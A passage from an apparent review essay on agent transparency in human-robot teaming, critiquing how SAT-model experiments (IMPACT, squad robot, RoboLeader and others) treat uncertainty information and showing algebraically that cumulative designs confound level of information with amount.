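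The RoboLeader experiments treated the age of a report differently. The 2018 paper presents the message "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour", where "1 hour" is the time since the agent received the information, as a fuller version of the agent's reasoning. Bhaskara notes that the experimenters did not regard the time as a sign of the agent's uncertainty, although it seemed to create ambiguity for the operator. Still, an operator would want to know the age of a fog report, as with a weather report, because conditions may have changed.

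In the squad robot experiments, the Level 3 displays showed uncertainty about the present as well as the future. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) defines the uncertainty in Level 3 as "any uncertainty about what may occur". Yet its Level 3 display, as Cha and colleagues describe it, also put semi-opaque rings around areas where the robot was unsure of the conditions. In the second experiment, Bhaskara explains, a hazard whose exact current location was uncertain had a larger, semi-opaque field around its icon. The 2018 paper lists the icons themselves as Level 1 information, so the lowest condition showed the hazard and the highest added the uncertainty about its position. The highest condition also added semi-opaque blocks for resources the robot might use in the future, so the experimenters introduced both kinds of uncertainty in a single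 step.

Cha and colleagues name uncertainty in the heading of their section on Level 3 and also give it its own section, alongside those on the three levels. Most of the displays in the separate section show uncertainty about the present: whether an aircraft is hostile or friendly, where it is, and how far to trust a sensor reading. The separate section may therefore be more than a convenient layout. In their account of the second IMPACT display, a faded vehicle icon could mean uncertainty about either the vehicle's capabilities or its projected times, and an operator could not tell which from the icon alone.

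Doubt about the present, such as doubt about a hazard's position, makes predictions less certain, and a defender of the model could assign it to Level 3 for that reason. But the position itself also affects the prediction, and it belongs to Level 1. No published critic appears to have pointed out this inconsistency. Separating the position from the doubt about it can also mislead an operator who sees only Level 1. The map shows a precise symbol where the robot has only a rough estimate, so the operator will probably overestimate the robot's certainty.

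### What a single probability hides

Suppose the supply robot detects something on the track. It will block the route only if it is real, is an obstacle, and is still there when the robot arrives. The robot estimates the probabilities of these conditions as 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold. The chance of a blocked route is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.432.

If the robot is instead 0.6 sure that the object is real and 0.9 sure that a real object there would be an obstacle, the total is still 0.432. A display that gives only the final forecast would show 43 per cent in both cases, though the operator should respond differently in the two cases. With the original figures, the robot is fairly sure that something is there but less sure what it is, so it needs a better classification. The operator could look at the camera image and tell it whether the object is grass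 or a wall. With the figures swapped, the robot needs a better sensor reading, because its scanner may have picked up only dust.

Adding travel times shows how much this matters. Suppose the track takes 10 minutes if it is clear and 30 if the robot has to turn back, while a detour always takes 20. With a 0.432 chance of a blockage, the track takes 18.64 minutes on average, so the robot should stay on it. Suppose also that the operator can settle one question before the robot has to choose.

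With the original figures, learning that the object is real raises the chance of a blockage only to 0.48. The track would then average 19.6 minutes, still faster than the detour. The robot would also stay on the track if it learned that the object wasn't real, so checking whether the object is real can't change the route. Learning that the object, if real, is an obstacle raises the chance of a blockage to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the track's average to 24.4 minutes, so the robot should take the detour. There is a 60 per cent chance of that answer and a 40 per cent chance of learning that the track is clear. This second check therefore reduces the average journey to 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16 minutes, a saving of 2.64 minutes before subtracting the time the check takes.

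| | Real 0.9, obstacle 0.6 | Real 0.6, obstacle 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the route is blocked | 0.432 | 0.432 |
| Saved by checking whether the object is real | Nothing | 2.64 minutes |
| Saved by checking whether it is an obstacle | 2.64 minutes | Nothing |

The forecast of 0.432 is enough to choose between the track and the detour given the robot's current information, but it doesn't help the operator decide what to check. The case for Level 3 assumes that the operator can only accept or replace the plan, but operators can often also look through a camera, ask a colleague or send a drone ahead.

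Some evidence suggests that people respond differently to different kinds of uncertainty. In *Coping with Uncertainty*, Lipshitz and Strauss (1997) analysed 102 accounts people gave of their own decisions. Those who did not understand their situation mostly tried to reduce the uncertainty, such as by gathering more information. Those whose information was incomplete mostly filled the gaps with assumptions, and those torn between similar options weighed the pros and cons. These categories don't match Endsley and Jones's. The accounts also show what people remembered doing, which may not have been the best response. Still, they suggest that an operator who learns which fact is missing may simply guess it.

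More direct evidence comes from a 2013 experiment on automated air traffic control by Bass, Baumgart and Shepley. According to Chen and colleagues, people did better when the display showed the noise in speed and heading graphically than when it gave the system's overall probability, even when the display also gave the logic behind it. This favours showing operators where the uncertainty lies. But the displays also differed in format, and people may have found graphics easier to use than a number.

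The Level 3 view could accommodate all this by attaching a cause to the forecast. Cha and colleagues report that in the second IMPACT experiment, marking an outcome as uncertain without giving a number was useful, especially when the display could state the reason, such as the unknown condition of a road near a gate. An operator who reads that knows what to check. But the condition of a road is a fact about the present, so a Level 3 that includes such reasons covers more than projected outcomes.

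### The cost of marking every doubt

A map of ten detected objects would show thirty probabilities if each object had separate ones for being real, being an obstacle and staying in place. The redesigned IMPACT screen showed much less information about uncertainty, using the vehicle icons, hollow circles on the chart of projected success, and text. Cha and colleagues warn that even this much could harm the operator's performance. The National Academies found conflicting evidence on whether uncertainty information raises workload.

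Showing the doubts with fewer symbols makes each symbol harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues describe an icon that combines five layers of evidence about a risk, including disagreement, missing information and the quality of the evidence. They object that it has too many combinations to remember, and that icons with different meanings can look nearly identical.

Clutter depends partly on how the designer displays uncertainty, though. In an experiment that Cha and colleagues describe, people judged whether icons represented hostile or friendly objects. Those who saw only icons degraded to reflect the uncertainty did better than those who also saw numerical probabilities. A degraded icon takes up no more of the screen than a sharp one, so a designer can show uncertainty with the item it applies to without adding another item.

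A harder problem is that the agent may misjudge its own uncertainty. The National Academies warn that an AI system may lack the self-awareness to recognise when it is near the limits of what it can do. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, distinguish uncertainty that comes from noise in the data from uncertainty that comes from having too little data. Most machine-learning methods account for noise, but few account for a lack of data. A robot that has never seen a collapsed tent might therefore classify one as a bush and display a confidence of 0.95. This would be worse for its operator than no figure at all, because badly calibrated estimates "provide false information", as Bhatt and colleagues put it.

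Hiding the separate figures does not remove this error, because the agent still uses them to calculate its forecast. The forecast is easier to check against events, however. If the robot has predicted a 43 per cent chance of a blockage on each of a hundred routes, someone can count how many were blocked. To check the separate figures, someone would have to find out after each mission whether the object was real and what it was, and perhaps nobody will go back to look. But a forecast can pass this test and still be useless. Bhatt and colleagues point out that a model which always predicts the average rate is perfectly calibrated. If 43 per cent of routes were blocked, a robot that gave every route a 43 per cent chance would be right on average, but its forecasts would not help anyone choose between them.

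The travel times suggest that the robot could keep the display short by showing the forecast and only the uncertainties that could change the decision. For the object that is probably real but hard to identify, it would show "43 per cent chance of blockage" and "object type unclear", and leave out its small uncertainty about whether the object exists. This would add one item to the screen instead of three. It works only if the agent's separate estimates are good enough to pick out the right uncertainty. They would not be good enough for the collapsed tent, because the robot would have no uncertainty to report.

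## Why cumulative experiments cannot separate level from amount

Even if everyone agreed on the level of every item, most experiments on agent transparency could not show what each level contributes. They use a cumulative design, in which each condition adds information to the one below it, so operators who see Level 3 information also have the most to read. All 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed in 2022 compared less transparency with more in this way, and eight of them used the SAT model.

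### Choosing between two plans

Some of the results most favourable to the model come from the first IMPACT experiment, which Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) reported in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. College students acted as operators, and for each mission the agent offered Plan A, its top recommendation, and Plan B, its second choice. The students first monitored the vehicles and received four intelligence messages, two of which were relevant to the task. They then compared the speed, coverage and capabilities of the vehicles in each plan and chose a plan.

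Every student used each of three displays for eight missions. The Level 1 display gave only the basic plan, such as a search of one sector by a friendly boat. The Level 1+2 display added the agent's reasons, in a text box and in a sprocket-shaped chart with a wedge for each factor. The Level 1+2+3 display added see-through wedges and vehicle icons, and a line of text such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". The agent's top recommendation was wrong in three of the eight missions with each display because of outside information, such as the commander's intent.

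| Display | Correct use | Correct rejection | All decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Levels 1+2 | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Levels 1+2+3 | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Bhaskara gives the rates of correct use and correct rejection for the two fuller displays. The Level 1 rates follow from the gains that Mercado and colleagues reported for adding reasons, 11 points for correct use and 12 for correct rejection. The last column combines the two rates, weighted for five right recommendations and three wrong ones. A student who accepted every recommendation would have been right 62.5 per cent of the time, only slightly less often than students with the Level 1 display.

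The last step added 14 points to correct rejection but only 2 to correct use, too little to be reliable. Bhaskara concludes that the uncertainty information encouraged students to question the agent. They did not simply become more suspicious, or they would also have refused more of its right recommendations. But each student saw only three wrong recommendations per display, so a gain of 14 points is less than half an extra correct rejection per student.

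Response time did not increase, nor did workload as measured by questionnaire or eye tracking. Students rated the interface as more usable once it included reasons, and the last step did not change their ratings further.

The trust results are harder to attribute to a level. Students' trust in how the agent analysed information did not change, as Mercado and colleagues had expected, because the supporting information was always accurate. Trust in the agent's suggestions was higher with the fullest display than with the sparsest, but the middle display did not differ reliably from either. Bhaskara reports this result correctly in the section on trust, but later incorrectly summarises it as a rise from the middle display to the fullest.

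### What the last step added

Descriptions of the top condition differ. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, the 2018 paper on the model, describes it as adding "projection information, including uncertainty". Mercado and colleagues call the same step "the addition of uncertainty information" in a passage from the original article quoted by the National Academies.

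The screen fits the original wording better. The see-through wedges and icons and the sentence about fog all express doubt, and Bhaskara mentions no new forecast, such as an arrival time. The display therefore probably showed how uncertain the agent's projections were without adding new ones. Under the 2014 definition this still counts as Level 3, which would explain the later description. However, the 2018 paper says that a follow-up experiment separated uncertainty from "other projection information", which suggests that the original display contained both. This later summary is weaker evidence than the original article's wording and the description of the screen.

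The 14-point gain is therefore evidence about uncertainty information. Citing it as evidence that forecasts help operators catch an agent's errors would be a mistake, although readers could easily interpret it that way because of the label "Level 3".

### Why amount has no separate effect to estimate

The top display also gave students more to look at than the middle one, and the middle one more than the lowest. Some algebra shows why the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of the levels. Let *x*₂ be 1 if the display includes Level 2 information and 0 if it does not, and let *x*₃ do the same for Level 3. Level 1 is always present. If the levels contribute *n*₁, *n*₂ and *n*₃ items to the screen, the total amount of information is:

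*n* = *n*₁ + *n*₂*x*₂ + *n*₃*x*₃

Anyone who knows which levels are on the screen can work out *n*, so the amount never varies independently of the levels. Now suppose that an operator's score depends on both:

score = *a* + *b*₂*x*₂ + *b*₃*x*₃ + *cn*

Here *a* is a constant, *b*₂ and *b*₃ are the effects of Levels 2 and 3 as kinds of information, and *c* is the effect of one extra item of any kind. Substituting the formula for *n* gives:

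score = (*a* + *cn*₁) + (*b*₂ + *cn*₂)*x*₂ + (*b*₃ + *cn*₃)*x*₃

The experiment can estimate the three sums in brackets, but it cannot split them into their parts. Suppose each level contributes four items, and operators score 70 with Level 1, 80 with Levels 1+2, and 85 with all three. Then *b*₂ + 4*c* = 10 and *b*₃ + 4*c* = 5, which is two equations with three unknowns. Each row of this table fits the scores exactly:

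| Effect of each extra item (*c*) | Effect of Level 2 as a kind (*b*₂) | Effect of Level 3 as a kind (*b*₃) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 14 | 9 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 0 | −5 |

In the top row, clutter lowers the operator's score by one point per item, so both levels help more than the averages suggest. In the bottom row, Level 3 information is itself harmful, but the score still rises because the screen contains more information. Testing more people would make the three averages more precise but would not show which row is correct.

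The effect of amount need not follow a straight line. Suppose the kind of information makes no difference at all, and the score depends only on the number of items:

score = 90 − 40 × (½)^(*n*/4)

With 4, 8 and 12 items, this gives 70, 80 and 85, as each extra four items halves the remaining distance to 90. Someone who believes in the levels would explain the same scores as a 10-point benefit from reasons and a 5-point benefit from projections. The two explanations give different predictions for a display that cumulative experiments don't include, one with eight Level 1 items and nothing else, where the first predicts 80 and the second predicts 70.

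The overall accuracy in Mercado and colleagues' experiment (68, 80 and 86 per cent) follows a similar pattern to these invented scores, but correct rejection differs because its second gain was slightly larger than its first. The second step also seems to have added less to the screen than the first, with one line of text and some faded graphics compared with a text box and a chart. A larger gain from a smaller addition is some evidence that the kind of information mattered, but it is not conclusive, because a small addition might be all people still needed to spot a mistake.

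The amount of information could improve decisions if operators benefit from more relevant information of any kind, though not from more words alone. In that case, two further reasons might have helped as much as a statement of uncertainty. With trust, even irrelevant information may have an effect. The National Academies cite research in which explanations that contained no meaningful new information encouraged people to rely too much on automation. Amount is therefore a serious rival explanation for a rise in trust. It is a weaker one for a rise in correct rejection without a fall in correct use, because that requires people to tell wrong recommendations from right ones.

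The experimental literature often treats level and amount as the same thing. Boyce and colleagues write that the amount of information displayed in their squad-robot experiment "corresponded to the levels of the SAT model". Bhaskara similarly writes that the level of transparency rises with the amount of information.

Bhaskara's 2017 review also came close to stating the confound. It lists how much information to show and what type to show as separate open questions, and notes that it is unclear which information in the higher conditions improved trust. But it attributes this to differences between the studies, some of which added uncertainty where others added predictions. The algebra shows that the problem would remain in a single study, or in any number of studies with identical displays. Van de Merwe and colleagues also describe the cumulative approach. They observe that the effect of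 transparency on workload may depend on more than the amount of information, for instance on the design of the display, but they do not conclude that cumulative experiments confound level with amount.

### The missing combination

Cumulative experiments have another gap, which would remain even if amount had no effect. With Level 1 always on the screen, a designer can include or leave out Levels 2 and 3, which makes four displays. The cumulative design tests three of them:

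| | Without Level 3 | With Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Without Level 2 | 70 | Not tested |
| With Level 2 | 80 | 85 |

Chen and colleagues suggested in 2014 that the missing display, Levels 1+3, might be enough for an operator who is short of time. None of the experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review appears to have tested it, since all of them were cumulative.

The 5-point gain in the table is the benefit of Level 3 to people who already have Level 2. It does not reveal what Level 3 would do for people without Level 2. To see the difference, ignore amount and let *g* be any extra effect, positive or negative, that comes from having both levels together:

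score = 70 + *b*₂*x*₂ + *b*₃*x*₃ + *gx*₂*x*₃

The middle display gives *b*₂ = 10. The fullest display gives only the sum *b*₃ + *g* = 5, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of Level 3 by itself (*b*₃) from the effect of combining it with Level 2 (*g*).

Suppose first that people with Levels 1+3 would score 83. Then *b*₃ is 13 and *g* is −8, because Levels 2 and 3 largely duplicate each other. This could easily happen if forecasts convey reasons. For example, the expected times for two routes could show an operator why the robot left the road. Chen and colleagues would then be right that Levels 1 and 3 can be nearly sufficient, at least without time pressure. An experimenter who added Level 3 before Level 2 would also have credited Level 3 with 13 points and Level 2 with only 2, even with the same people and the same fullest display.

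Now suppose that people with Levels 1+3 would score 70. Then *b*₃ is zero and *g* is 5, so forecasts help only people who know the agent's reasons. An operator in a hurry who saw Levels 1 and 3 would have the forecasts to read as well but would gain nothing from them. Scores on each of the three tested displays would be the same in both cases.

Adding the missing Levels 1+3 display would close this gap but only partly solve the problem of amount. If Levels 2 and 3 contribute the same number of items and only amount matters, Levels 1+3 should score 80, the same as Levels 1+2. A score of 83 or 70 would therefore show that kind matters too. It would not show how much of each gain came from kind and how much from amount, because *x*₂ and *x*₃ would still determine *n*.

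### Separate groups

In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, each student used all three displays, so habits learned with one could have affected how they used the next. Boyce and colleagues avoided this in the first squad-robot experiment by randomly assigning 45 college students to three groups of 15, each of which used a different display. The students watched the robot travel through six scenarios and answered questions about it, but they had no decisions to make.

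Group 1 saw green, yellow or red icons for the robot's perception, battery, mechanical condition and communications. Group 2 also saw the red and green zones on the map, and Group 3 saw all of this plus the resource forecasts and uncertainty markings. Before and after watching the robot, the students answered an 11-item trust questionnaire with a maximum score of 77.

| Group | Trust before | Trust after | Change |
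|---|---|---|---|
| 1: current status | 54.6 | 52.7 | −1.9 |
| 2: with map zones | 57.2 | 60.7 | +3.5 |
| 3: with forecasts and uncertainty | 61.5 | 60.1 | −1.4 |

Trust rose only in the middle group, Group 2. The changes differed significantly across the three groups (p = .045), but no pair of groups differed significantly. Another questionnaire about trust in robots did not show this pattern. Groups 2 and 3 finished with almost the same level of trust, and their changes differed mainly because Group 3 started four points higher, before its members had watched the robot. With only 15 people per group, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

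*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Operator Trust* (2015), a conference abstract that appears to describe the same experiment, reports that people who received more transparency information trusted the agent more. This fairly describes the final scores if it means that Groups 2 and 3 ended above Group 1, but it does not fit the changes during the experiment, because trust fell slightly in the group with the most information.

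Separate groups prevent experience with one display from carrying over to another, and random assignment makes it less likely that the groups differ in other ways, but neither changes what is on the screens. Group 3 still saw everything Group 2 saw, plus more, so *x*₂, *x*₃ and *n* rose together, as they do when one person uses every display.

Boyce and colleagues explain their trust result by the amount of information displayed. They suggest that participants found a display with more information more trustworthy than a minimal one, but less trustworthy than one showing only what they felt they needed. The kind of information could explain the result equally well, because forecasts of low resources, or zones marked as uncertain, may have made the robot look less dependable.

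The experimenters also asked which parts of the display people had used or found useful. Eleven people in Group 2 named the map zones. In Group 3, twelve named the basic status icons, three named the zones, and nobody named the forecasts or the uncertainty markings. Boyce and colleagues infer that Group 3 went back to relying on the basic display.

When asked during the scenarios what type of hazard the robot had last crossed, people in Group 3 scored 81 per cent, against 79 per cent in Group 2, so they must have been looking at the zones. None of the eight questions asked directly for a forecast, so there is no similar check on whether anyone used the forecasts. If nobody did, any difference between Groups 2 and 3 would come from the clutter the forecasts caused, or from the uncertainty markings, and not from knowing what the robot expected.

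### Whether steady workload rules out amount

A defender of these experiments could reply that extra information takes effort to process, so if amount were driving the results, workload should rise from one display to the next. Often it did not. Boyce and colleagues expected the extra information to raise workload but found no increase, and Mercado and colleagues found none either. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which summarises two experiments on the SAT model, concludes that operators can benefit from more transparency without a higher workload. These researchers were addressing the practical question of whether transparency burdens operators, not the confound, but their results are the best support for this reply.

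The answer fails because steady workload is evidence only that the extra information did not overload people. The scores of 70, 80 and 85 could still have risen because people had more information, which can help them without raising their workload.

Workload is also a poor measure of the amount of information displayed. As van de Merwe and colleagues point out, additional information can require more effort to process, but it can also make the agent easier to assess. These effects might offset each other, leaving an operator's workload rating unchanged.

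The evidence that workload stayed steady is not very strong either. In Boyce and colleagues' experiment, average workload in Groups 1, 2 and 3 was 38.1, 37.2 and 41.4 on a 100-point scale. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between Groups 3 and 2 runs from about −8 to +17 points, so the experiment could have missed a substantial increase.

Two of the studies in van de Merwe and colleagues' review found an increase in workload. In one, people's eyes rested longer on the squad robot's display as its transparency increased. In the other, ratings on the NASA questionnaire rose, mainly for physical demand, and the experimenters attributed this to the extra text. Most of the other studies that measured workload found no change, and a few found a reduction.

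The results for time are also mixed. Response times did not rise in Mercado and colleagues' experiment but did in the follow-up, and the 2018 paper suggests that operators spent longer reading the fuller displays. Bhaskara also describes a route-planning experiment in which people guided a team of soldiers and a robot between checkpoints. Those who saw reasons for the routes, with or without predictions, spent longer at each checkpoint than those who saw only the routes.

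That experiment also shows the confound when added information makes performance worse. People who saw the reasons used less fuel than people who saw only the routes. People who also saw predictions of resource use did better than the routes-only group but worse than those who saw only the reasons. Bhaskara suggests that the predictions may have hindered them. But this group also had the most to look at, so the crowded display could have hindered them more than the predictions helped.

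How much information was added can sometimes help to choose between the explanations. In the first of the two RoboLeader experiments, people who saw the reason for a route change, such as dense fog, accepted fewer wrong recommendations than people who saw no reason. In a third group, which also saw the report's age, this benefit largely disappeared. Bhaskara attributes the loss to too much information, whereas the 2018 paper attributes it to ambiguity. Ambiguity is more likely, because the extra information was only a single time, such as "1 hour", which takes almost no effort to read but leaves the operator unsure whether the fog is still there.

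## What happened when uncertainty was added separately

In the first IMPACT experiment, the top display added everything that counted as Level 3 at once. A follow-up on a redesigned screen added forecasts and uncertainty in separate steps. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2016) presented it, along with a focus group and a flash test, in which people see a screen only briefly. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) followed as a journal article.

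College students again directed unmanned vehicles to defend a base, choosing between the agent's Plan A and Plan B. Plan B was better about a third of the time, according to Chan's (2017) review of the experiment in *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain*, a University of Adelaide thesis. Chan also objects that the first IMPACT experiment forced people who disliked both plans to pick one. The objection applies here too, so a student who rejected Plan A may only have thought Plan B less bad.

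The least detailed display, Levels 1+2, showed the basic plan, the weight the agent gave each factor, and written reasons, such as that the vehicle called Panther could avoid pedestrians. The middle display, Levels 1+2+3, added each plan's projected success and a sentence of forecasts. The most detailed display also included a statement about the agent's uncertainty.

The abstract of the 2020 article lists different displays, with basic information, then reasoning, then uncertainties, but no forecasts. Its results (better decisions, better trust calibration, steady workload and slower responses) match earlier accounts of the follow-up, so the abstract probably leaves the forecasts out, but someone who read only the abstract would conclude that the students' displays went straight from reasoning to uncertainty.

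The table combines accounts from Chan, Bhaskara and the 2018 paper on the model, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct decisions | Most with uncertainty shown |
| Correct use | Lowest with Levels 1+2, highest with uncertainty shown |
| Response time | Longer with uncertainty shown than with Levels 1+2 |
| Workload | No significant increase |
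| Trust in the agent's analysis of information | Highest with uncertainty shown |
| Trust in the agent's decisions | Highest with Levels 1+2+3 |
| Usability | Highest with Levels 1+2+3, lowest with uncertainty shown |

The results for correct use and usability need some caution, because Bhaskara notes that the 2016 paper gave no statistics for them. The paper also did not report correct rejection separately, even though that was the measure uncertainty information had improved most in the first experiment.

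### What the extra step isolates

The follow-up allows a new comparison between two displays that differ only in their uncertainty information. But several of the reported differences are between the displays with the most and the least information, which differ in forecasts as well as uncertainty. Response time, for example, was longer with the most information than with the least, and either addition could have caused the delay. Either could also explain why correct use was highest with the most information and lowest with the least.

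Usability and trust in the agent's decisions are more informative, because both peaked on the middle display and were lower on the one that added uncertainty. If those drops are reliable, adding uncertainty caused them. Stowers and colleagues wrote cautiously in 2016 that usability "appeared to decrease" with uncertainty while performance rose.

Even a reliable difference between the two fullest displays would show only what uncertainty adds for someone who already has reasons and forecasts. Treating uncertainty as a separate addition raises the number of possible displays from four to eight, but the follow-up tested only three. It did not test uncertainty with reasons but no forecasts, or uncertainty with the basic plan alone. The fullest display also still had the most to read.

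The first experiment partly fills one gap. Its top display seems to have added uncertainty without new forecasts, which makes it close to reasons plus uncertainty. Correct rejection rose by 14 points with that display. The two experiments' screens differed too much to compare this gain with the follow-up's results and work out whether forecasts make uncertainty more or less useful. The follow-up moved most of the transparency information to an area below the map and replaced the sprocket-shaped chart with sliding scales.

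### What the uncertainty statement told operators

According to Bhaskara, the follow-up's uncertainty statements consisted of something the agent was unsure of and the assumption it made to deal with it. Bhaskara quotes one that began "It is uncertain how long the search will take" and continued "The agent assumes that the man will be found quickly".

The opening sentence expresses doubt about a future event, so it belongs to Level 3 under the 2014 definition. The assumption is also about the future, but the agent cannot get from its information to its recommended plan without it, so it is part of the agent's reasoning, or Level 2. Chan comes close to this distinction by describing the uncertainty information as covering "assumptions incorporated in its actions", but still treats it as a single addition. No published critic appears to have separated the two parts.

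Stating an assumption and stating that something is uncertain could affect a decision differently. Suppose Plan A's aircraft arrives in 5 minutes and can search for 20, while Plan B's arrives in 10 and can search for an hour. Plan A is better if the man turns up quickly, and Plan B if he doesn't. An operator who learns only that the search time is uncertain knows that either plan could turn out better, but needs the agent's assumption to know which case it has planned for. If the operator then receives intelligence that the man is hiding, they have a good reason to choose Plan B.

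So the fullest display may have improved decisions because it supplied a missing part of the agent's explanation, not because it showed uncertainty. The follow-up always showed the assumption and the uncertainty together, so its "uncertainty" condition mixed two levels. Comparing a display that states only the assumption ("Plan A assumes a short search") with one that states only the uncertainty would show which part helped.

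The assumption may also help explain the trust ratings. Operators trusted the agent's analysis most when the display showed uncertainty, but trusted its decisions most when it did not. They may see an agent that discloses a guess as candid about its information, and the 2018 paper suggests that showing uncertainty can build trust in an agent's ability to know its limits. But the disclosure also gives operators reason to doubt a plan based on the guess. This explanation is speculative, and it does not fit the first experiment, where only trust in the agent's suggestions rose.

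### Forecasts without uncertainty

If uncertainty information makes operators question an agent, adding forecasts without it should improve correct rejection less. Chan's own experiment provides a rough test. Twenty-seven staff of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group identified ships as friendly, neutral or suspect, with advice from an agent that relied on a drone's sensors. The agent was right on 14 of the 20 ships in each session and wrong on the other six because it had no access to the ship's own radar and identification system, which the participants could see.

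Each participant used all three displays. The Level 1 display showed coloured threat ratings, the second added text explaining the ratings, and the third added text with projections. None of the displays added uncertainty as a separate item.

Chan reports two measures from signal detection theory as well as the rates of correct use and correct rejection:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

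Here *H* is the rate of correct use, *F* is the rate of misuse, and *z* converts each rate into a position on a standard normal curve. Sensitivity, *d′*, is higher when people are better at telling right advice from wrong. The bias, *c*, is negative when they lean towards accepting advice, whether or not it is right.

| Display | Correct use | Correct rejection | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
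| Level 1 | 83.9% | 82.7% | 1.99 | −0.01 |
| Levels 1+2 | 93.7% | 75.9% | 2.23 | −0.33 |
| Levels 1+2+3 | 97.6% | 81.5% | 2.66 | −0.34 |

Adding reasons made people more willing to accept the agent's advice but did not reliably improve their ability to judge it. Adding projections improved that ability (*p* = .008) without changing their bias toward accepting the advice. The rate of correct rejections did not differ reliably between the three displays, but each session had only six wrong recommendations, so only a large change would have been detectable. The 5.6-point rise from the middle display to the fullest amounts to about one more correct rejection for every three people.

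This only loosely fits the idea that information about uncertainty helps people reject bad advice more than forecasts do. Chan's participants already rejected more than 80 per cent of the wrong recommendations with the lowest-level display, against 55 per cent in the first IMPACT experiment, so they had less room to improve. They could also check the agent against other instruments. However, the gain in *d′* is evidence that forecasts can help operators judge advice even when they get no warning about uncertainty.

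Other Australian experiments have found a stronger tendency to agree with the automation. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, summarise a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which greater transparency lowered correct rejection and sensitivity and increased people's bias towards the automation. In two earlier experiments, Tatasciore, Loft and colleagues found that transparency improved sensitivity, but mostly by raising correct use. People may take a display's detail as a sign of quality and not check it. Warning them that the agent might be wrong seems an obvious remedy.

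### Confidence in the advice

Tatasciore and colleagues tested such a warning in 2024 with 131 undergraduates. For each mission, an automated adviser called the Recommender proposed one of two unmanned vehicles, and participants had 25 seconds to accept it or choose the other. The right choice depended on each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and detectability, the weight of each factor, and route conditions such as rain.

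The Recommender was right in 75 per cent of missions. Roughly half the participants also saw whether it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, having learned in training that these meant 90 and 60 per cent. Everyone completed 100 missions with a low-transparency display, roughly Level 1, and 100 with a high-transparency display, roughly Levels 2 and 3. The high-transparency display added the agent's calculations and the projected effect of conditions on each vehicle.

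This design has an advantage over the follow-up by Stowers and colleagues because it combined confidence information with both the sparse display and the full one, instead of adding it only after everything else. But the experiment cannot separate the effects of Level 2 from those of Level 3, because the high-transparency display added both at once.

High transparency improved correct use and sensitivity, sped up correct decisions, lowered workload and raised ratings of trust and usability. Correct rejection of wrong advice was no better than with the sparse display, although high transparency made many of the Recommender's mistakes visible. When the Recommender had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, for example, the rain symbol was missing from the chart, and participants could have caught the error by comparing the chart with the map.

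Confidence information made no overall difference to any measure, but participants did use it. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, they accepted its correct advice less often and rejected its wrong advice more often. They also took longer and reported a higher workload. Their sensitivity did not change, so they became more suspicious without getting better at telling good advice from bad.

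Tatasciore and colleagues attribute the lack of an overall effect to the equal number of high- and low-confidence missions, whose effects roughly cancelled out. For accuracy, the effects should not cancel exactly. In 100 missions with these labels, the Recommender's advice is labelled highly confident in 50 and is right in 45 of them. It is labelled somewhat confident in the other 50 and is right in 30. Suppose the labels make people 10 percentage points more likely to accept highly confident advice and 10 points less likely to accept the rest. With highly confident advice, they gain 4.5 correct decisions when it is right and lose 0.5 when it is wrong, for a net gain of 4. With somewhat confident advice, they lose 3 when it is right and gain 2 when it is wrong, for a net loss of 1. The overall gain is three correct decisions in 100 missions, which a comparison of two groups of about 65 people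 could easily miss.

The labels were of little use partly because accepting advice is still the better choice when it has a 60 per cent chance of being right. Confidence information helped more in a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, which Tatasciore and colleagues discuss. Pilots received advice about ice on their aircraft. Those who saw the system's current confidence, rather than its overall reliability, relied less on wrong advice. The system was right 89 per cent of the time when its confidence was high, but only 25 per cent when it was low. The next table shows how often two simple strategies would succeed if both labels were equally common and there were only two choices.

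| Reliability at high and low confidence | Accept everything | Refuse low-confidence advice |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% (Tatasciore and colleagues) | 75% | 65% |
| 89% and 25% (McGuirl and Sarter) | 57% | 82% |

Some pilots reported disagreeing with all low-confidence advice. With the 2024 labels, they would have lost ten points by using the same strategy. A display showing the agent's confidence can therefore help or hurt depending on how low the confidence goes, even if every figure is accurate.

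Tatasciore and colleagues had also expected low confidence to prompt people to consult the detailed display at the right moments, so that confidence and transparency would help more together than separately. They found no such effect on accuracy. Their abstract states that transparency did not alter the effects of low confidence, but their results include one exception. The difference in workload between high- and low-confidence missions was larger with the detailed display. This would make sense if low confidence did prompt people to study the extra information, but without making them more accurate.

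### Why the results conflict

A confidence label conveys one kind of uncertainty, the probability that the agent has recommended the better plan. Tatasciore and colleagues distinguish this from uncertainty about the environment, such as how fog will affect a vehicle's speed. It also differs from the chance that the plan will succeed, which the 2014 definition puts in Level 3. If Plan A has a 30 per cent chance of finding the man and Plan B has a 5 per cent chance, the agent should be very confident in recommending Plan A, even though that plan will probably fail.

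| Experiment | What was uncertain | How the display showed it | Result of adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Effects of conditions such as fog | See-through graphics, a sentence | More correct rejection |
| Stowers and colleagues | Matters such as search time | Graphics, a sentence with an assumption | Best decisions, lower usability |
| Selkowitz and colleagues | Hazard positions, resource use | Semi-opaque fields and blocks | No further benefit |
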